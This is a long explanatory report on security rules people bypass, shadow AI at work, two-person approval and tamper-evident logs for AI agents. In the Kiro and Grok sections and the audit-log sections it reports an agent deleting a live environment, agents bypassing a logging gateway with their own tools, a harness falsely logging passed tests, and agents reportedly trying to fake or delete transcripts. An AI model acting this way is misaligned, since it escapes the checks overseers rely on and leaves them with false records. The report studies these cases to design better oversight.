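Suppose an employee will tolerate 15 minutes of security work a day and the existing rules take 14. Adding a 3-minute check exceeds this budget by 2 minutes. The employee may then drop an old rule that protects much more than the new one, so adding a safeguard can make the company less secure. Beautement and colleagues therefore advise using the budget where compliance matters most, which in practice means abolishing some low-value rules before adding others. The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* point out that the perceived burden of a task matters more than the measurable burden, so timing a check won't show how much of the budget it uses.

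Seventeen interviews can't establish where the limit lies, or whether a person has a single limit. Without a way to measure the budget in advance, a manager can explain any lapse by saying the budget had run out. Later studies offer stronger evidence of a conflict between security and productive work than of a budget. *Comply or die is dead*, for example, analyzes interviews about why 126 employees didn't comply with policies, and again identifies a perceived conflict between the two.

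Some employees who find an official security rule unworkable make up their own protection, a practice that security researchers led by Iacovos Kirlappos named "shadow security." *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) links it to the burden of compliance and lost productivity. Employees might, for instance, lock a shared password in a drawer because the approved system takes a week to create a new account. They still care about security, and the company can use their substitutes as a starting point for a rule that people would follow.

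Companies often respond with training. In interviews for *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024), managers of security awareness programs all knew that some policies were hard to follow, but they had few ideas for fixing them and didn't think that was their job. Training may raise an employee's estimate of the danger, but it doesn't reduce the effort of complying, and it uses up some of the budget itself. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making the secure option the default, so that acting insecurely takes extra effort.

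### Staff who use unapproved AI tools

Many office workers now face this choice with AI. An employer may approve one chatbot and forbid the others, to keep company data away from outside providers. If the approved tool is slower or weaker, an employee can open a better one in a browser or on a phone. Researchers call the unapproved use of AI at work "shadow AI".

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries and found that 58 percent used AI at work. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites the study's further findings that free public tools were more common than employer-provided ones (70 percent to 42 percent), that some 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and that 61 percent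 had avoided revealing their use.

Those figures don't explain why people avoid the approved tool, but an August 2025 survey by the news site Cybernews comes closer. Of the 1,003 employed US adults surveyed, 59 percent used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, MarketingProfs reports. About half of employees had approved tools, but only 33 percent said these fully met their needs, according to Journal of Accountancy. Of those who shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools, 57 percent said their direct manager knew. That is close to the 50.7 percent in the German machine survey, and the effect on the expected penalty is the same.

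A ban also burdens some people more than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked at companies that prohibited generative AI. They didn't want to give up the gain in productivity, and one described the choice as whether to "use it behind the scenes" and keep the job. Another explained how hard it is to press a series of buttons to find a chat message while everyone in a meeting waits. A rule that takes most staff a few extra minutes may burden these employees far more, and a designer who considers only the average employee will overlook this.

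Doctors describe similar gaps. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analyzed written answers from a survey of 357 physicians who already used AI. Some used ChatGPT through personal accounts for second opinions and paperwork, and said it made up for shortcomings in their hospitals' systems. The answers date from the winter of 2023 to 2024, when the available tools were much weaker than they are now.

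Not all unapproved use bypasses a rule, however. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British family doctors, a quarter of whom used generative AI in their clinical work. Although 85 percent of respondents said their employer hadn't encouraged it, only 3 percent said their employer had prohibited it, so most of these doctors had no ban to get around. A survey that counts all unapproved use as rule-breaking will exaggerate how common bypassing is.

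Banning public AI tools raises the penalty for using them but doesn't reduce what an employee gains from them, and an employee who uses a personal phone is unlikely to be caught. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which a ban barely changes the risk, though the result depends on the numbers its designers chose. An employer can instead reduce the gain from using unapproved tools by approving one that is as good as the public ones and reviewing requests for new tools in days instead of months. Anthropic's auto mode applies the same idea to coding agents.

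None of these surveys followed a company before and after it supplied a better tool, so they don't show how far unapproved use would fall. The approved tool would also have to stay competitive. A convenient machine guard will probably still be convenient next year, but an AI tool can become the worse choice within months because a rival company released a better model.

### People who mean harm

Making compliance easy does nothing to stop a thief or a saboteur. In the inequality, their gain from a bypass is the stolen data or the damage, and the saved effort hardly matters. Cutting the guard's 30 seconds to zero doesn't change that gain, so a company that expects deliberate attacks still needs blocks, detection and penalties.

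Making compliance easier can also improve detection. If 300 employees at a company bypass a data safeguard each month to save time and 2 do so to steal, an investigator who checks one bypass at random has less than a 1 percent chance of finding a thief. If an easier safe route reduces the innocent bypasses to 20, the chance rises to 1 in 11, and the investigator has only 22 cases to check. Fewer innocent bypasses also leave fewer openings for outsiders. An attacker could use prompt injection against an agent that a well-meaning employee has connected to company files without approval.

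Convenience can also make misuse easier. An approved AI assistant that can search every company document saves hours for honest employees, but also for someone collecting trade secrets to sell. That person has permission to use the assistant, so they don't need to bypass anything.

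## The case for requiring two people

A two-person rule makes theft harder, because an employee who wants to sell company files must also recruit or deceive a colleague. It also helps with honest staff, because a second person may notice what a tired colleague overlooked, and a developer who would click through a risky prompt alone may hesitate to ask someone else to approve it.

### From launch keys to code review

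The best-known two-person rule protects nuclear weapons. It is meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). That wording covers both mistakes and sabotage. Units mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present during any task.

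The second person has to understand the task well enough to notice when the first does something wrong. The US Air Force requires both members of a team to be certified under its Personnel Reliability Program, to know the safety and security requirements of the task, and to be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The US Department of Energy's rule for its own sites similarly requires each person to have technical knowledge and to be positioned where they can spot a mistake. A guard who doesn't know what the wires do would not qualify as the second person when an engineer rewires a component.

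The US Department of Defense bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 covers information about how a person might deliberately set off a weapon without authorization, and someone with that knowledge could more easily fool a partner.

The two officers in a Minuteman missile crew check a launch order against codes in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock. Each also holds only one of the two launch keys, and the slots are too far apart for one person to turn both keys together. If one officer had both keys and could reach both slots, the other's consent would be optional. The Air Force allows people to break the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens staff or the security of a weapon, but war plan exercises don't count as emergencies.

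The equivalent in computing is dual authorization. One engineer proposes a change to a live system, and the software applies it only after another engineer approves it. The approver needs to see the exact code or commands, because a description such as "clean up old billing data" could describe many different commands. The approval should also lapse if the first engineer edits the change afterwards, because the approver hasn't seen the new version.

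One person can get around a two-person rule more easily in software than in a missile silo. An engineer may have a second account, or administrator rights that allow them to turn off the approval rule. An engineer can also ask an AI agent to write a change and then approve it, in which case the records may show two names although only one person has looked at the change. If the agent runs with the engineer's credentials, and those credentials can approve changes, the agent can write and approve a change without anyone looking at it.

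An organization can split a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, so that no one person has it. The secret is represented as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of five employees gets a different point on the line, away from the axis. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret, but one alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. With five holders, work can also continue when one is on holiday. The scheme is weakest when two holders combine their points, because whoever controls the computer they use can then copy the whole secret.

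### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 4 percent (20 percent of 20 percent). Independent means that the second reviewer is just as likely to miss a bad action whether or not the first one missed it.

Real reviewers seldom fail independently. If the approval screen cuts off the end of a long command, neither reviewer sees that part. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they share a weakness.

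Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with what they call the beta-factor model. It divides each reviewer's misses into a share *β* that comes from a cause affecting both people and a remainder that is independent. If *p* is each reviewer's overall miss rate, the shared cause makes both miss a fraction *βp* of bad actions. On the other actions, each reviewer independently misses a fraction *r*, set so that the overall rate still comes to *p*:

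*r* = (1 − *β*)*p* / (1 − *βp*)

The share of bad actions that both miss is then

*βp* + (1 − *βp*) × *r*²

If two reviewers check the same 1,000 bad actions, with *p* at 20 percent and *β* at a quarter, each misses 200. Both miss the same 50 because of the shared cause. Each also misses 150 of the other 950, or 15.8 percent, so by chance both miss about 24 of the same ones (950 × 0.158²). In total, about 74 bad actions, or 7.4 percent, get past both reviewers, nearly double the 40 expected if their misses were independent.

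| Share of misses with a common cause | One reviewer misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| A quarter | 20% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Half | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If reviewers share a quarter of their misses, adding a third reviewer only reduces the miss rate from 7.4 to 5.4 percent, and even a hundred reviewers could not get it below 5 percent. Fixing the shared cause would help more. If the screen displayed the whole command, and reviewers then caught problems in those 50 actions as often as in the rest, two people would miss about 2.5 percent.

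These rates are invented, and in the model a shared cause either makes both reviewers miss a change or has no effect. In practice, a misleading summary might only make both more likely to miss something. A company could measure its own rates by planting harmless changes that reviewers should reject and recording who catches them. If two reviewers each missed 20 of 100 planted changes, and 7 of those were the same, their mistakes would overlap about as much as in the example.

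### Relying on the other person

The calculation assumes that people review as carefully in pairs as they do alone. They may not, because of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when others share it. Each reviewer may skim a change because they know the other will also check it.

With enough loafing, two reviewers catch no more than one careful reviewer would alone. Suppose a quarter of each person's misses still come from a shared cause, but each person's miss rate doubles to 40 percent because they rely on each other. Of 1,000 bad actions, both now miss 100 through the shared cause. Each also misses a third of the remaining 900 independently, so both miss another 100 by chance. Together they miss 200, the same number one careful reviewer would have missed.

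Deference to seniority has a similar effect. A junior engineer who sees that the head of the department has approved a change may assume it is fine. Suppose each engineer misses 20 percent of bad actions when reviewing independently, but the junior one accepts the senior's approval without review half the time. Together they let through 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12 percent of bad actions, three times the figure for independent reviewers. Hiding the first verdict until the second person has recorded theirs would remove much of this effect and add almost no work. Loafing is harder to prevent, because people know they have a partner even when they can't see the partner's answer.

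### Double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have often required two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient gets it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares the answer, perhaps by holding up a syringe and asking, "That's five milligrams, isn't it?" Records may not show which kind took place, so *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, warns that a documented check isn't necessarily an independent one.

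The evidence that double-checking works is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) searched five databases and found 13 relevant studies. Ten were observational and three were randomized trials, one of them in a simulated setting. Only one of the three good-quality studies found a significant association between double-checking and fewer errors, according to Patient Safety Solutions. None of the 13 found a difference in harm to patients, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site.

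*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Most nurses did the required double-checks, but the checks were rarely independent. Primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, were very common. They did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with one nurse checking alone. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

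An older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, did find a benefit. It recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. If the second nurse had independently caught 80 percent of what the first one missed, simple multiplication would put the rate at about 0.6. The much smaller actual drop suggests that the second nurse caught about 29 percent, though this probably understates how well the nurses checked, because some errors may happen after the check.

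Nurses also skip parts of the procedure. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation with planted errors, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 percent did any of the other items. The 2026 review of adherence lists barriers including frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. People bypass other safeguards for much the same reasons.

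Some evidence supports having a second nurse check. Patient Safety Learning (2020) reports that when nurses in the observational study double-checked a drug that didn't require it, errors were less likely and less serious. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when a colleague asks for help because something looks odd than when a rule requires the check. But the nurses who volunteer for extra checks may simply be more careful. A retrospective audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, also found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. It only compared errors with one another, so it can't be used to estimate how many errors the checks prevented.

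The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organization that studies drug errors, argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that a shortage of good studies is no reason to give up the practice. It recommends using independent double-checks judiciously, and has ranked checklists and double-checks together as only the fourth most effective of seven ways to reduce errors. Its defense of the practice is fair, because nurses so rarely checked independently that the observational study provides little evidence about what independent checks would achieve. But the study does show how hard it is to get busy people to check independently by writing a rule, and a company that requires two approvals for every software change should expect the same difficulty.

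### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers users on the social network X. Its system prompt, a set of standing instructions, affects every answer, so one employee who can edit it can change what millions of people read.

In February 2025, Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. He said xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

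The second change went live at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, sometimes in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said an unauthorized modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company wrote in a statement that VentureBeat reproduced.

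xAI had a review rule, and someone bypassed it, apparently on purpose, though the public has only the company's word that an employee acted alone. A rule that reviewers should approve each change doesn't ensure that two people are involved if one person can still deploy an unreviewed change. To ensure that, xAI would have to configure its servers to reject any prompt that lacks a second person's approval, even if an administrator submits it.

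xAI promised additional checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team working around the clock, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub, where anyone could comment on changes. The prompts did appear there, and Newsday quoted from them the same week. Publication can help outsiders notice a bad change, but only after it has gone live, and they have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

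The new measures did not prevent a third failure. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to its own code, but did not describe the update as unauthorized. Controls on who may change a system do little to stop the company's own staff from making a dangerous change through the normal process when they don't recognize the danger.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon's case involved no rogue employee. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, engineers let Kiro change a live system, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A 13-hour interruption followed, four people told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, 2026).

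Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, though they normally would have. The employees also described an earlier disruption involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

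Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". In a statement on its website, it attributed the interruption to a misconfigured role with overly broad permissions and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon's statement also called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had told the Financial Times that "both instances" were user error and that the other one had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". The two replies are consistent only if the other event happened outside AWS or had no effect that Amazon counts.

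The two sides disagree more about blame than about what happened. On either account, one engineer's permissions were enough for an agent to delete a live environment. Amazon points out that Kiro requests authorization by default, but the request goes to the engineer already using it, not to a second person. Amazon is right that a human with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an agent can reach the destructive command sooner, which leaves the engineer less time to have doubts.

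After the incident, AWS required peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on. A colleague who saw the words "delete and recreate the environment" would quite possibly have stopped the change, but might well have granted access if shown only a request for access to fix a fault.

A dispute over approvals for changes to Amazon's retail site followed in March 2026. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the site had four severe incidents in a week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a longer run of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, reported in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated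 code* that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before it goes live. Both accounts could be accurate if the reset applies to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

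A senior reviewer is less likely to defer to the author, which favors the reported rule. But senior engineers have limited time. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, by Roytburg's figures, and wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. If agents double the number of changes each engineer writes, reviewers have half as long for each one unless the company adds reviewers. Hurried reviewers tend to miss the same hard cases. Companies can leave easy cases to automated checks, though a person reviewing after such a check may add little.

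### Access to model weights

Two-person rules are easier to sustain for actions that are rare and very serious. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls protecting Claude Opus 4. The company aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. An attacker who stole one employee's credentials would still need a second person's approval.

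The rule also constrains Anthropic's own staff, who are the operators here and have the best opportunity to get around its safeguards. It fails if two of them collude or the same trick fools both. Anthropic therefore also uses egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so copying them out under this limit takes time, during which someone may notice. Human approvers can get tired or defer to a senior colleague, but neither problem affects a bandwidth limit, so the two controls are unlikely to fail for the same reason. They would still share a weakness if one administrator could switch off both.

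### Two people for a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as a camera that compares passing faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

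This requirement does not apply yet. The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

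The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the Act's preamble allows fairly light ones. Under *Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the system's operator, both may work for the same organization, and it may be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. An operator who has just announced a match could therefore ask a colleague at the next desk to confirm it.

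Even two reviewers who never speak to each other would be prone to the same mistake. The software searches a large database for the face most like the one on camera, so when it is wrong, it tends to present someone who looks similar. A resemblance strong enough to mislead one reviewer is likely to mislead the other. They would do better if one of them had different evidence, such as proof of where the matched person was that day.

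The Act also lets EU or national law waive the requirement for a second person in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

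## The case for records that cannot be altered unnoticed

Lawmakers who let border officers act on a match without a second check can still require a record each time they do. Supporters of this approach accept that some overrides are necessary. A worker shut in behind a machine guard needs the escape release, and a patient may need a drug before a second nurse is free. Supporters would let the person on the spot go ahead, and make sure that nobody can later hide what that person did or rewrite the record of it.

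People have less reason to tamper with a safeguard when they have a legitimate way to override it. The record of an override also protects anyone who had a good reason for it, because the reason was on file before anyone knew the outcome. Such a record could settle disputes like the one over Grok's prompt, where the public had only xAI's word that an employee acted alone.

### What an override record needs to hold

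Suppose an engineer has an AI agent delete old invoices from a live database, overriding a block on deletions. A useful record would look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | J. Ortiz, signed in to her own account |
| When | 9 June 2026, 02:14 |
| Which safeguard | Block on deletions in the live billing database |
| Exact action and arguments | Delete all rows dated before 1 January 2020 from the table "invoices" |
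| Reason given | Disk 98 percent full, payments about to fail |
| Outcome | 41,200 rows deleted, payments continued |

The arguments are the values that decide what an action does, such as the name of a table or the recipient of an email. Without them, an entry like "deleted rows" could describe routine cleanup or a disaster. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the seven minimum audit fields in a draft internet standard for agent authorization include the action requested but not its arguments. The outcome needs a separate entry, because nobody knows it when the override happens and adding it later to the first entry would alter that record.

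*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that stores eight fields for every agent action. One field holds the approver's identity and the approval prompt that person saw, which would help an investigator if the person under suspicion had approved a misleading summary. Others cover the documents the agent had read and its software version. None records the approver's reason. An override log needs a field for this because a reviewer otherwise can't tell an emergency from a shortcut, although people in a hurry may type "urgent" every time.

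### How a chain of hashes exposes an edit

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the text's hash. The hash is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash. Changing a single digit in a log entry therefore changes the entry's hash.

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) used hashes to link records. They started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to remove or replace an entry without leaving signs. Digital files have no binding, so Haber and Stornetta proposed a time-stamping service that includes information from earlier requests in each new certificate.

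An override log can do the same by storing the previous entry's hash in each new entry. The hashes below are invented and, at four characters, much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Override | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ortiz deletes 41,200 old invoices | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Chen lifts the export limit and sends 9,000 customer records to a supplier | 7c1e | b84d |
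| 3 | Ortiz restarts the payment server without a second approval | b84d | 25fa |

Suppose Chen later changes "9,000" to "90". Anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets a different result, say e306, while entry 3 still contains b84d. Chen can fix the mismatch by putting e306 into entry 3, but this changes the hash of entry 3 from 25fa to 61d9. If there were a fourth entry, Chen would have to change that too, and every entry after it.

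A computer can do all this in moments, so the chain alone exposes tampering only by people who can't rewrite the rest of the log. But the last hash depends on every entry before it, so if someone has kept a copy of 25fa where Chen can't alter it, the rewritten chain won't match it.

Chen could also cut entries off the end. The first two entries form a valid chain, and so does the first one alone. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made by AI agents, therefore has the verifier compare the log with a final hash and an entry count, both kept elsewhere.

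### Who holds the checkpoint

A copy of the latest hash is called a checkpoint, and it protects the log only to the extent that its holder is independent of the company running the log. If that company holds the only checkpoint, it can rewrite both. Haber and Stornetta saw that a dishonest time-stamping service could still prepare a whole fake chain, long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) reports that a company called Surety has used their ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the New York Times. Surety could not rewrite its log unnoticed without also replacing the old newspapers kept in libraries.

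A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If a company files one every midnight, an engineer who controls the log can rewrite any of the day's overrides until midnight. More frequent checkpoints are cheap. Bindschaedler and colleagues filed one after every 100 events on a public blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They think using a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. An auditor or time-stamping service that both sides accept may be simpler and cheaper.

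Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, found a way to protect entries between checkpoints. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the key to authenticate an entry, hashes the key to make the next one, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over the machine can't work out earlier keys from the current one, so they can't forge older entries. They can delete older entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when the two machines next communicate. The method doesn't protect entries written after the takeover, because the intruder then controls what the machine writes.

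That scheme works well against an outsider who captures one machine, but less well against a company that owns both, because the company can recompute everything from the trusted machine's copy of the first key.

Several recent designs for agent logs leave the checkpoint to whoever installs them. The published version of *BioFirewall* has a connection for an outside store but doesn't run one. Kodathala (2026) concedes that in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that decides which actions an agent may take, someone with full access could rewrite the entire log undetected unless the last hash is held elsewhere. Zhang (2026) designed the log in *Right to History* for agents on personal computers, where the person whose overrides it records is also the person best placed to change it, because a user with full control of the machine can stop the recorder and rebuild the log.

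*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven widely used commercial tools for tracing what agents do and found that none made its stored traces tamper-evident.

### Checking one entry among 80 million

A regulator with a checkpoint may want to verify a single override. With a simple chain, the company has to supply enough of the log for the regulator to recompute every link between that entry and the checkpoint. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a structure based on a Merkle tree, which makes the proof much shorter.

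The computer hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash is left at the top. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records, whose hashes we can label A, B, C and D. Hashing A and B together gives AB, hashing C and D together gives CD, and hashing AB and CD together gives the top hash, which serves as the checkpoint.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry and two hashes, D and AB. The regulator hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the top hash. If the top hash matches the checkpoint, the entry is genuine, and the regulator hasn't had to read any other entries.

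Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree, and therefore one hash to the proof. The length of a proof thus grows with the logarithm of the log's length:

| Entries in the log | Hashes in a proof |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 |
| 1,024 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 14 |
| 80 million | about 27 |

Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes (14 hashes of 32 bytes each) for a log of 10,000 entries. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3-kilobyte proof for 80 million events, where a chain might need 800 megabytes.

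Their design also lets the log's keeper prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged. This matters because a company could show one version of its log to an auditor and another to a regulator, each with a valid top hash. The auditor and the regulator can catch this by comparing their top hashes and demanding proof that both come from the same log. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof and, according to Zhang, protects billions of certificates. Its logs are open to everyone, whereas a company would probably publish only the top hash of its override log.

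These records expose tampering only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that if the keeper of a log knows nobody will audit an entry, the keeper can alter it without risk.

### An unaltered log can still be incomplete

Hashes can show that nobody has changed a log's contents (integrity), but not that the log contains everything it should (completeness). An engineer who keeps an override out of the log can hide it without defeating a hash.

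Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. To make the claim checkable, the firm must specify four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao's checkable version of the claim covers emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each one is sent, a signed-in person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash.

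The agent writes its own signed, hash-chained log, an authorization server records the permissions people approve, and a mail gateway records every email that leaves the firm.

The agent's, server's and gateway's records agree on one email. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. A second email went to a press address. The agent's log contains only a confirmation from its own chat window, and the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, this email alone disproves the firm's claim. The server's log for the hour of a third email was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved it.

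A hash chain can't reveal the last problem. The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains three and passes every check. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

Zhao proves the general point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends only approved emails. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log. The log, its signatures and its checkpoints are identical in both. An auditor who reads only that log must therefore reach the same verdict in both, and a verdict supporting the firm's claim that the agent sent only approved emails would be wrong in the second. One violation would refute such a claim, but supporting it takes an independent record in which any violation would show up.

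The proof assumes that the gateway's record is accurate and outside the control of the team being audited. In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the server. This separation is probably enough to catch a developer acting alone, but not a firm whose management wants to hide something.

A log can miss actions even when the operator has installed a system to record them all. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent programs whose own tools for running commands and changing files were still enabled. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway, and the gateway's hash chain would still have verified.

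### The 28 false logs

Zhao supports the argument with an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*. They studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent, pass messages between the model and its tools, and write the log. They altered the harness of the coding tool aider so that it wrote false logs as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed.

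The harness also kept a hash chain over its own log. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which was bound to happen because the harness computed the hashes after it had falsified the entries.

The researchers also had a separate process keep a ledger that the harness couldn't write to. The ledger recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing it with the log exposed all 28 falsehoods. Anything found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log had been fabricated.

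The researchers knew in advance what was false in those runs. In a harder test, they set the rules of comparison before producing any logs, and detected 64 of 66 alterations. The check for fabricated or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Groups of three people who carefully read a different set of logs did much worse. By majority vote, they spotted 37 percent of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10 percent of the unaltered ones.

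The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran as released, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Refusals for this reason or for an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs. These gaps were accidental, but gaps like them would help someone hide an override, because the missing record would look like another glitch.

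An outside ledger can also record false information. When the researchers had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, the false result entered the record of messages too. Only the record of programs exposed the change, because it held the code the test program had returned to signal failure. An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite that record as well. Dai and colleagues therefore also retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the ledger. Such independent copies are available when a company rents its model from an outside provider, but not when a developer's own employees run its model, unless the developer gives someone else a copy.

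The agent may also try to change the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts.

### Article 12 and the right to erasure

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording ..." throughout their lifetime. According to Zhang, Article 19 requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they cover an agent only if its use, or the product it is part of, counts as high-risk.

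Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording without specifying which records are needed to settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm could log events faithfully and still be unable to show that a person approved each email. Zhang adds that the article seems written for a central provider who controls the log, which doesn't fit an agent running on someone's own computer.

A permanent record of overrides shows what named employees did, and the exact action it records may include a customer's details. People may have a legal right to have such data erased, but deleting an entry would break the chain. Kodathala handles this by encrypting the sensitive content and, when someone requests erasure, clearing that content but keeping the row. An auditor can still verify the chain but can't read the erased content.

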